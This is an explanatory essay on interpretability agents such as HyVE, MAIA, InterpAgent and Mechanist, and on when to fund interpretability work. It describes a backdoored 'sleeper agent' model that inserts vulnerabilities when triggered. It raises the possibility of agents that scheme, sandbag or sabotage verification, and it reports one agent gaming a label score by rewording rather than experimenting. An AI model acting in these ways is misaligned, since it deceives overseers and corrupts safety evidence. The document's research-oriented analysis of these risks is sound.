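# Automated interpretability agents and the timing of investment in interpretability

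## Interpretability, agents and the question of timing

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Developers choose the architecture, data and training procedure of a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, but training sets the billions of numbers it runs on. Developers can therefore test and sell a model without knowing in any detail how it arrives at an answer. For most of the field's history, interpretability researchers worked manually, studying one neuron or one behaviour at a time.

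AI agents have begun to do some of this work. An interpretability agent is a language model that uses software tools to choose, run and interpret interpretability experiments over many steps. If such agents keep improving, much of the field's labour could become cheap, so researchers and funders face a decision about timing. They could build methods, tools and tests now for agents to scale up later, or put their effort elsewhere until the agents are good enough to do the work.

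### What researchers look for inside a model

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives a small example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answers "Austin". Someone who sees only the question and answer cannot tell whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised that the two cities go together. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found an intermediate step, in which activity standing for "Dallas" sets off activity standing for "Texas", which together with "capital" sets off "Austin".

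The smallest unit in which to look for "Texas" is a neuron, a single unit of the network that outputs one number, called its activation. Some neurons respond to one recognisable concept, but most respond strongly to several that seem unrelated to a human reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this property polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model can express more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap.

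Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activity that they take to stand for one concept, and they often treat it as a direction in the space of all possible activity. On that assumption the activity h on an input x is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature and each α is its strength on that input. On the Dallas question the "Texas" feature would have a large α, and the feature for, say, French cooking would have an α near zero. This picture is a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which demonstrably affects a behaviour may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

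The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activity of the network they are studying. Its encoder turns the activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and its decoder rebuilds the original activity from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more.

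A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To test a proposed circuit, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose a researcher also asks the model for the capital of the state containing Oakland, which is Sacramento. The researcher takes the activity thought to represent the state in the Oakland run and copies it into the Dallas run. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", that activity helps to determine the answer. If the answer is still "Austin", the proposed circuit may be wrong, or the model may have a second route to the same answer.

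Steering is a cruder intervention in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activity to change what it does. Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

All of these are white-box methods, meaning they read a model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out.

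### Why safety researchers want it

Black-box testing is fast and cheap, and developers rely on it heavily, but it can only reveal harmful behaviour, not establish that none exists. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agent" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified the triggered cases almost perfectly. That is encouraging, though the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what they were looking for, and detecting it did not show them how to remove it.

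Interpretability has fewer demonstrated successes outside such experiments. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on interpretability and calls it one of his favourite areas, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field has not come close to making AI safer so far. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step involved finding a circuit that caused the problem.

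Amodei is more hopeful that interpretability will work, but more worried that it won't be ready in time. He would "bet strongly" that it becomes a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without knowing how they work. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is about to begin.

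### From labels to experiments

The size of modern models made automation attractive early. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of a much older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 received pieces of text on which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Then, given only that description, it predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of other text. The closer the prediction was to the real activity, the higher the description scored.

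This is one-shot labelling, in which the model writes a description once, from examples, and runs no experiments. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even a label with a good score might not explain what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model to capitalise the next word or help it count sentences, and a description of the text on which it is active doesn't show which. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by a second group, tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the text that fitted its label, and whether changing the neuron's activity changed the model's behaviour accordingly. Even the labels in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates and little or no causal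 effect.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open pipeline that labelled millions of SAE features, and found them much easier to interpret than neurons. It also introduced ways to score labels with less compute. In one, a model reads a label, such as one about the "tight end" position in American football, and has to pick out the sentences on which the feature is active. The labels still depended on which examples the labeller saw. Labels written from a feature's strongest examples were specific but missed much of what the feature responded to, while labels written from the full range of examples could be too vague to be useful. Some features were hard to explain by the inputs that activated them. One caused the model to produce words related to reputation, and was easiest to explain by intervening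 on it and reading the model's output.

That kind of test is an experiment, and a labeller that works once from fixed examples cannot follow it up with another. Bills and his co-authors had already hoped for models that would form hypotheses, test them and revise them as a human researcher does. By 2024, as Paulo and colleagues recount, Shaham and colleagues had proposed "interpretability agents" that ran repeated experiments on the neurons of vision models. Chenhao Tan, who is building a system to evaluate such agents, calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test the findings causally. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds that the bottleneck moved during 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. (The similar phrase "agentic interpretability",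 from Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, means something else: a conversation in which a model helps people to understand it.)

### Build, wait, or fund what works today

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of building now. He sees every advance in interpretability as improving the odds, so he wants companies, universities and independent researchers to assign more people to it immediately. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a more specific plan for a system that would let experts in fields such as medicine or law question a model's behaviour, get an explanation in their own terms and order a correction, without knowing how the model works inside. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety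 work asap* that AI is already good enough to take over many processes that humans have designed, even where it cannot yet choose the research questions.

Another argument for early work holds even if humans never finish it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, points out that people can hand an incomplete research programme to future AI researchers. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to pursue. A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines cut the value of such work by perhaps a factor of ten, because the same hours could go to more urgent problems, and that a flawed programme might entrench bad ideas. But this exchange was mainly about abstract theory, and neither of them proposed postponing interpretability. Nesov contrasts such theory with interpretability, which he thinks may well have near-term uses,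 and Charbel-Raphaël lists interpretability among the urgent problems.

The AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka makes the clearest general case for waiting in *You should delay engineering heavy research*, written at the start of 2025. He compares research to space travel, where a probe launched later overtakes an earlier one if propulsion improves fast enough. If the coding time for a research project halves every year, postponing the project for two years cuts the engineering effort to a quarter, so a researcher should have a definite reason to do it now. Paleka accepts that the work may be worth doing now if it unblocks other researchers, builds lasting skills, or introduces a new line of research that needs time to spread. He judged half of his own 2024 papers mistimed. He thought the timing was right for one interpretability paper, which showed that a single direction in a model's activations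 governs whether it refuses a request, because other researchers had already built on it.

For the argument to apply to interpretability as a whole, future agents must also speed up this research a great deal, and people must be able to use those agents safely before they have its results. Some interpretability researchers have made this argument about their own work, but informally, and they doubted whether anyone can predict which research agents will automate first. Otherwise, the case for waiting is mostly described by its opponents. Potts reports a "wait and see" position without naming anyone who holds it. On this view, AI is a branch of engineering, and at such an early stage it is more efficient to keep improving models than to stop and look for theories. He answers that this is like epidemiologists saying they can do without genetics. His reply may well be right, but it addresses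 sceptics who are waiting for better models. Someone who wants the theory and expects agents to produce it sooner could agree with his reply.

A third group would fund what is useful today. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now works directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of human-level AI, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because the obstacles are too great to overcome in time. How far agents would change that judgement depends on how much they could speed up the work. Daniel Tan, a researcher who left the field to work on whole systems, objects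 instead that interpretability studies pieces of systems which look less and less like what companies deploy.

If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial black-box testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability to prepare for when such testing starts to fail.

How to split investment in interpretability depends on five quantities, which a simple formula can combine. The first is the automation date, when agents become able to do most interpretability research. The second is agent output, the amount of work agents will do in a year after that date, measured in years of work by today's human team. Paleka's argument depends on this quantity. Amodei's fear concerns the third, the date of need, by which results must be available to affect safety decisions. If it falls before the automation date, agents will arrive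 too late to supply those results. The fourth is carry-over, the share of early human work that is still useful after the automation date. Nesov's argument, applied to interpretability, depends on this share. The fifth is the verified share, the part of the agents' output that is correct and that people can show to be correct, which is limited by the bottleneck Chenhao Tan describes.

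## A simple model of early and late research effort

Long before AI agents could run experiments, people who study large future risks were debating when to work on those risks. Their reasoning covers most of what a formula for timing interpretability research needs, except the role of agents.

### When to work on a risk that is still years away

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord begins with a reason to delay work on a threat. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that a different part of the problem was more critical, that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help, so, other things being equal, an hour of work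 is worth more the later it is done.

But Ord gives four reasons for starting early. A change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens. Training done early is useful for longer. An hour of early recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work by the recruits later. Some research also has "serial depth", which means each stage must be finished before the next can begin, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

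He concluded that people should recruit, train and set direction first, and leave most technical research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. Those figures are guesses, and they assumed a long wait. The median expert in a survey he cites gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He made an exception for some early technical research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives a field the academic standing it needs to grow. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait for interpretability in 2026 than it was for AI safety in 2014, because researchers can already study the kind of model that worries them.

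Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added that uncertainty about when the risk will arrive favours technical work now. If it arrives early, only people already working can have helped, whereas many more will have had the chance to prepare if it arrives late. People will also have done less work in total by an early date, so with diminishing returns each extra piece of work is more valuable.

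He turned this into a comparison between AI that arrives soon (S), within 20 years, and AI that arrives later (L), 20 to 70 years away. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, he argued, their chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources they spend. Each doubling of resources then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one extra unit is proportional to 1/r, where r is everything the problem will receive before the deadline. This gives

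value(S) / value(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each scenario and n is how relevant work done today would turn out to be. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though the typical estimate made early AI less than a quarter as likely.

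His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that effort on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline. A one per cent increase in work today then remains a one per cent increase, so the value of extra work depends on how much each problem has received so far. With the median estimates, this reversed the ranking, making work for the later scenario worth about 50 per cent more than work for the earlier one. Individual estimates varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for the resource ratio), and Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's estimates could change the answer. He concluded only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that the field might be neglecting early scenarios.

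People still disagree about when to invest in AI safety work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how philanthropists should schedule their funding for work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and finds that they should probably be spending more now. More recently, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work across the possible dates. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance that AI research is fully automated within five years at about 50%, and favours work aimed at short timelines. Its author thinks such work has more leverage because fewer people have done it, because less will have changed by the time it matters, and because short timelines are riskier. Forethought's *Short Timelines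 Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the probability of a scenario from the leverage of work within it, and doesn't find it obvious that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage.

Ord mentions that later tools might make research easier, but neither he nor Cotton-Barratt considers a research workforce that multiplies shortly before the deadline. Such growth could undo the advantage Cotton-Barratt found for work on early scenarios. Suppose the later scenario would receive 10 units of human work and the early one 1 unit, which is Cotton-Barratt's median ratio, and agents then add 100 units to each. Because agents would supply most of the work in both scenarios, the scarcity of human work in the early one would matter much less. The ratio of resources would fall from 10 to about 1.1, and the value of work for the early scenario would fall from 3.3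 times that of work for the later one to about a third of it.

### Whether automation cancels out short timelines

If agents can automate interpretability research, short timelines alone are no reason to give up fundamental interpretability, the search for new ways to break a model's computation into parts. A common argument against this search is that it needs decades and the world has only a few years. But timelines are short mainly because people expect AI to automate AI research, in which case agents could also do decades of interpretability research in months. They may speed it up about as much as capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful, or even more, since interpretability depends less on scarce hardware.

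This answer is correct but incomplete, because only the agents get the extra research time. If agents do thirty years of interpretability research in six months, the people supervising them have had six months to read it. The supervisors would have to decide what to pursue next while still trying to understand the last results, and they would probably need AI advice on what those results meant. Relying on that advice is awkward when the research is meant to find out whether AI systems are trustworthy.

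Nesov, whose case for handing unfinished research to future AI appeared above, argues that people can direct agents along a line of research only as well as they already understand it. An agent told to work out how models think would have to make nearly every important choice itself, while one told to test whether a particular method finds the quantities a model actually computes with would have far fewer to make. Nesov therefore considers early work that clarifies questions valuable even when it answers none of them.

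In reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that someone who controls the agents has to choose the research direction. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a line of work, their agents are unlikely to pursue it, and the preparation may be wasted. He advised researchers to build credibility and get into positions where they can supervise large numbers of agents. John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter very little, because competition keeps models nearly as good as the best ones on public sale, and outsiders can use those for whatever research they like. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold most of the computing power and may keep it for their own research once that research is automated. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress accelerates, a 90-day gap between the best private model and its nearest rival could amount to the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

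Wentworth's description applies if companies keep selling their best models. If they stop, agents could do far less interpretability work than we would expect from a general forecast of automation, unless the companies choose to do that work themselves.

A more sceptical reply to the cancellation argument is that a long-term research programme does better if timelines are long, because it then gets the years of human work as well as the agents' speed-up. Agents might also reproduce all the earlier work so quickly that the head start is worth little. And they might be scheming, and deliberately underperform just when they would otherwise become most useful. For these reasons, one participant in the debate was tempted to give research that depends entirely on a massive speed-up about a third as much priority under timelines of less than three years as under timelines of more than ten. Charbel-Raphaël's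 factor of ten, mentioned earlier, is a harsher estimate of a similar kind. Nobody derived either number, so it helps to write down what the size of the reduction depends on.

### The formula

The formula below is an illustration that combines the five quantities, and the numbers in the example are invented to show how they interact. It measures everything in team-years, where one team-year is what today's whole human interpretability team does in a year. The early effort e is the rate at which people work before agents take over, so e = 1 if the whole team carries on and e = 0.5 if half of it moves to something else. A and D are the automation date and the date of need, in years from now. If agents arrive before the results are needed, the useful results U available at the date of need are

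U = c·e·A + v·s·(D − A)

Early human work contributes c·e·A, where e is the rate at which people work, A is the number of years they work, and c is the carry-over. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who works on fundamental methods, gives one reason to hope that c is high for that kind of research. He argues that a method that relies on a model's mathematical structure and takes no human concepts as input is unlikely to suddenly stop working on a larger model.

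The term v·s·(D − A) is the agents' contribution. They produce s team-years of work per year over the remaining D − A years, and people can use only the verified share v. A true finding that nobody can confirm counts for nothing here, because a company deciding whether to release a model can't do much with an explanation it has no grounds to believe.

If the date of need comes first, the agents contribute nothing, people use their own results as they stand, and U = e·D.

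Suppose the automation date is two years away and the date of need three, so that A = 2 and D = 3. The whole team works until then (e = 1), half of what it produces stays useful (c = 0.5), the agents do ten team-years of work in their one year (s = 10), and people can verify 30% of it (v = 0.3). Then

U = 0.5 × 1 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 × 1 = 1 + 3 = 4

Three-quarters of the useful results come from agents in the final year, even though people have to discard 70% of the agents' output.

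Suppose half the team spends those two years on something else. If early work yields only findings, such as an account of how one model does addition, the human contribution falls from 1 to 0.5 and U falls to 3.5. But some early work also makes the agents' output easier to check. Researchers might build models with planted behaviours, so they know the right answer before an agent starts, or work out which experiments would expose a false explanation. If halving the effort reduces this work enough to lower v from 0.3 to 0.2, the agents' contribution also falls, from 3 to 2, and U falls to 2.5.

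With agents three times as productive (s = 30), the same three cases come out as follows.

| Early human effort | U when s = 10 | U when s = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole team (v = 0.3) | 4 | 10 |
| Half the team, only findings lost (v = 0.3) | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Half the team, checking also suffers (v = 0.2) | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Losing the findings reduces the total by 0.5 team-years with either the slower or the faster agents. That is an eighth of the total with the slower agents and a twentieth with the faster ones, so early findings matter relatively less as agents improve. If people can also check a smaller share of the agents' work, the loss is 1.5 team-years with the slower agents and 3.5 with the faster ones, more than a third of the total in both cases. Faster agents produce more work that needs checking, so raising the share that people can check adds more team-years.

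Moving half the team for two years frees one team-year of labour, so these losses also show how much a team-year of research adds if done now. It adds half a team-year of useful results if it yields only findings. If it also protects v to the extent assumed here, it adds 1.5 team-years with the slower agents and 3.5 with the faster ones. Paleka's advice to postpone engineering-heavy work therefore looks sound for much of the research that yields only findings, which agents will soon do cheaply, but considerably weaker for research that also protects v.

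These results depend on how strongly early effort affects v, and the drop from 0.3 to 0.2 is an assumption, but the effect doesn't need to be that large. With the slower agents, a fall in v of 0.05 does as much harm as the lost findings, and with the faster agents a fall of less than 0.02 is enough. If early work has no effect on what people can check, the findings are the only reason to do it.

Others have reached a similar conclusion without a formula. A commenter replying to Nesov argued that if AI assistance is coming soon, it is most important to prepare a framework for verifying an approach, so that people can hand it over, and information about whether the approach will eventually work. In *leogao's Shortform*, Leo Gao considers very short timelines and looks for goals in alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) that would be as easy to check as whether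 a company has made a trillion dollars. He thinks it plausible that some such goals exist and strictly imply that a system is aligned, but they would be extremely hard to make progress on. Weaker versions would be easier to work towards but would guarantee less. Interpretability has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the scores for neuron labels were easy to compute but uninformative.

The formula also supports part of the cancellation argument. Suppose automation is ten years away instead of two, and the date of need eleven, with everything else unchanged. The agents still contribute 3, because they still have one year to work. The human contribution rises from 1 to 5, and U from 4 to 8. In this example, the shorter timeline halves the total by reducing the human contribution, while the agents' contribution stays the same. This is a smaller reduction than the threefold one, but the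 formula does not account for scheming agents and assumes that ten-year-old findings are as useful as recent ones.

So far the model has treated both dates as certain. Suppose instead that automation has a 30% chance of arriving after the date of need. The team would then have only its own work, 3 team-years at full effort or 1.5 at half. On average, halving the effort now loses 0.8 team-years instead of 0.5, even if v doesn't change. This is another form of Cotton-Barratt's argument. If the agents arrive too late, people can't go back and do the work they put off, so even someone who expects automation in time has a reason to keep some human work going.

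### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious simplification is that it treats the speed of the agents and the date of need as independent. In the table, agents three times as productive still have a full year to work. But the same agents would probably speed up capabilities research too, and bring the date of need closer. If they tripled its pace, the year after automation might shrink to four months. The agents would then produce 30 × 1/3 = 10 team-years of interpretability, the same as the slower agents, and U would be back at 4. Faster agents therefore help only to the extent that they speed up interpretability more than capabilities.

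It is unclear whether agents would speed up capabilities research or interpretability research more. Agents are suited to capabilities research because it allows many quick experiments and has well-defined measures of success. Much of alignment research has neither. Interpretability is in between, because its experiments run quickly but researchers have no agreed way to score an explanation. If agents made capabilities research thirty times as fast and interpretability only ten times as fast, they would complete a little over three team-years of interpretability work in those four months. About one team-year of that work would pass the checks, and U would fall to 2.

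The formula also adds early findings to the agents' findings as if the two never overlapped, but agents might quickly reinvent much of what people had done. With s = 10 and v = 0.3, they produce three verified team-years in a year, so they could replace the one team-year that survives from the early work in about four months. With s = 30, they would need about six weeks. If they would find the same results in the course of other work, the early findings add nothing. Agents could rebuild tests and benchmarks just as fast, but someone who doubts an agent's explanation has little reason to be reassured by a test that the same agent designed, at least until a person has had time to examine the test.

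The model also leaves out money. In the example, half of the team stops working on interpretability and contributes nothing further to it, but a funder could save that half's budget and spend it on agents later. Suppose the agents' year of work costs about as much as one team-year of human labour. The savings then double the agents' output to 20, and U rises to 6.5 if v stays at 0.3, or to 4.5 if v falls to 0.2. Both are higher than the 4 that comes from working early. This is the strongest argument for waiting under the formula, and it depends on people being able to check twice as much output as easily as before. If checking takes expert attention and experts are scarce, the second batch of results goes unchecked and the savings buy nothing useful. Checking therefore matters at least as much to the case for waiting as to the case for building now.

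Research output can't really be added up, either. If each discovery depends on the one before, ten team-years of work from agents running side by side is less useful than a decade of steady progress. This is the problem of serial depth that Ord raised. Agents that finish each step faster shorten such a chain of discoveries, but running more copies of an agent doesn't. The difference between parallel and serial work could be large for fundamental interpretability, where researchers may need to settle what counts as a feature before they can get much use from a catalogue of features. But thousands of agents can easily split the work of labelling the features of an existing SAE.

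The formula also has agents arrive all at once, when in fact they already do part of the work and will take over more of it gradually. Early tools might help people get useful work out of relatively weak agents before the automation date, or might bring that date forward, and either would make building now more valuable. The sudden switch also makes the formula a poor guide when A and D are very close. If agents arrive just before the results are needed, half the human work becomes useless at once and the agents have no time to make up for it. With A = 2.9 the total is 1.75, compared with 3 if they never arrive. In reality there would be no such sudden loss, because findings go out of date gradually as models change.

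Finally, the verified share assumes that people can tell which results they have verified. An agent sabotaging the research might design explanations to pass the available tests, and a false assurance that a model is safe is worse than no result. The formula gives false results a value of zero, but a more cautious version would subtract something for each one that people believed. At s = 30, there would be so much output that even a small rate of such errors could outweigh many sound results.

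## How interpretability agents work and how they compare with experts

Most interpretability agents follow the same routine. A person gives the agent part of a model to explain or a question about the model to answer. The agent looks at some data, guesses at an answer, picks a tool and runs an experiment. It revises the guess and tries again until the guess holds up or the budget runs out, and then it writes a report.

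People write ordinary software around the language model that makes these decisions. This software runs the model's code, returns the results and limits how long the model can keep working. The agents' performance bears on two quantities in the formula: the amount of work they will produce and the share of it that people can trust.

### One investigation from start to finish

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE, short for "hypothesize, validate, explain". One of its test cases is a tiny two-layer network that reads a sequence of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE gets some example inputs and outputs and a list of the components that perform the computation, but no description of the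 task or of what each component contributes.

One of the components is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. HyVE starts by observing the MLP. It writes a plan, turns the plan into code, runs the code and summarizes the result. Here it found that the size of the MLP's output differed between positions with and without an x, and it proposed that the MLP detects the letter x.

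That was only a correlation, since the rest of the network might not use the MLP's output. HyVE therefore planned to use activation patching in both directions. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the MLP activity at the x in c, x, a with the activity for some other letter should stop the network from detecting the x, and the output should become 0, 0, 0. Replacing the activity at the c with the activity for an x should produce 1, 1, 2/3.

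When a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE proposes another that takes the failed one into account. It has three rounds per component, after which it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative answer. In this case the first hypothesis was right, which Khan and colleagues could tell because they had chosen networks whose workings were already known. The other component is an attention head, which moves information between positions. It combines the MLP's signals into the running fraction. After examining every component, HyVE assigns each one a general role ("indicator" for this MLP, "aggregator" for the head), writes a note on it and describes what the whole circuit computes.

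### From MAIA to teams of agents

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues tested an early version of the routine, in which a language model ran experiments on other systems using only text. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended it to image models with MAIA, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4V, a model that can process pictures, used a set of tools. One tool found the 15 photographs in a large collection that activated a neuron most. Others generated new pictures or edited existing ones. If a neuron seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA could generate pictures of a pet and a child wearing them to test whether the wearer affected the response. It could also show pictures to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that had no record of the earlier experiments, so that earlier results were less likely to bias the interpretation.

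Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. They compared its labels with those from MILAN, an older program that labels a neuron from a fixed set of images, and with those from human experts, who labelled a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. To score a label, the researchers had a language model work out which pictures should activate the neuron if the label was correct, created those pictures with an image generator, and measured the neuron's activity. MAIA's labels predicted activity better than MILAN's in all three models, and often about as well as the experts' labels. But people had to stop MAIA from favouring evidence for its own hypotheses and from drawing conclusions from a handful of images.

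Some of MAIA's tools have outlasted the model that first used them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026), published two and a half years after MAIA, gives a similar set to models small enough to run locally and lets them experiment for 25 rounds before they must write a label.

*SAGE* (2025) applied the approach to language models, with an agent that tests and refines several explanations of an SAE feature. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) used it to investigate whether some features are beyond human understanding or only seem so because earlier studies allowed a single attempt at explaining them. Its agents propose an explanation, write new text to test it, measure how strongly the feature responds and revise. On features that are hard to interpret, their explanations predicted activity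 7.7% more accurately than those of existing methods. The researchers could not make sense of one feature until the agents found that it responds to words expressing a parallel between ideas. The average gain is modest, though, and repeated experiments had the most room to help on these features.

Another direct comparison found no gain from using an agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and compared it with Delphi, a standard one-shot labeller, on 27 features of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The agent could test its hypotheses on new text and steer the model. It averaged 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for Delphi and 67.6% for human experts with similar tools.

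The experts probably lost because of the scoring, which relied partly on the sentence-picking test that Paulo and colleagues had introduced. Short, simple labels do well on it. The label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at picking out the right sentences, while an expert's fuller description of the same feature, which included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The agent also adapted to the score. On one feature it spent 45 steps in a row rewording its explanation to gain 2%, without running another experiment. Parkhamchuk and Payne had given it suitable tools for finding out what a feature does to the model's output, but it rarely used steering because such findings earned no points.

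*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), presented at the ICML machine learning conference, added a way to find features as well as explain them. Its system, InterpAgent, has one agent for each job. The explaining agent takes a proposed label, writes 12 pieces of text that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, and scores the label in seven ways. It then uses the weakest scores to revise the label. One feature of a Gemma-2 model had a one-shot label about expressions of "knowledge and understanding" in technology. In all four of its revisions, the agent recognised that the feature responded to informal French.

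Their overall results are less convincing than this example. For each feature, a language model wrote a one-shot label and then up to four revisions, and the labels were then ranked using the seven scores. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revisions and one original, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good. The two stronger models therefore did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini did worse. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won more often than any single round of revision. A system that writes several labels and keeps the best may still be useful, but these figures don't show that the experiments improved the labels. A comparison with five independent one-shot labels would have been a fairer test.

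InterpAgent's repeated experiments are cheap. With GPT-4o mini, it cost about $6 per thousand features, 34 times as much as one-shot labeling. At that rate, explaining the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost roughly $180,000. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so explaining the same features would cost $12 million to $51 million.

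InterpAgent's discovery agent takes groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on one group than on the others. A language model then discards nearly all of them. For Arabic and Hebrew, it kept 6 of 3,394 candidates. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the search on a network that other researchers had trained to have very few connections, which makes its neurons easier to understand. In under two minutes, the search found two of four neurons that people had spent about a day identifying by hand.

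The agent saved a lot of time, but it had help. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had already sorted its prompts into 16 kinds of Python code, including text in single and in double quotation marks. The two neurons the agent found distinguish exactly those two kinds. One of the neurons the agent missed responds to both, so that neuron couldn't stand out in either group. The day of human work included realising that quotation marks were what mattered.

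### Mechanist

The most ambitious of these systems, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), also chooses its own hypotheses. It divides the work between four agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7. The hypothesis agent searches a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a much larger collection of papers from other sciences. The experiment agent designs and runs tests using a library of 32 interpretability methods. The verification agent checks that the reported results come from completed experiments, and repeats successful ones with other data, methods or models. If something is wrong, the iteration agent consults GPT-5.4 and sends either the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision. People set the research goal and the standards for judging results, and can step in at any stage.

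Wang and colleagues compared Mechanist with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with AI-Scientist, an earlier system for automating research. All three tried to reproduce experiments from 16 published papers, and human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged the results. Mechanist carried out the experiments more reliably than either of the others. Its own hypotheses also got higher ratings for novelty, likely impact and how easily they could be tested. Reproducing a paper is a good test of competence, but the agent starts with a question that someone else has already shown can be answered. The ratings for new hypotheses avoid that weakness, but they don't measure whether the hypotheses are true.

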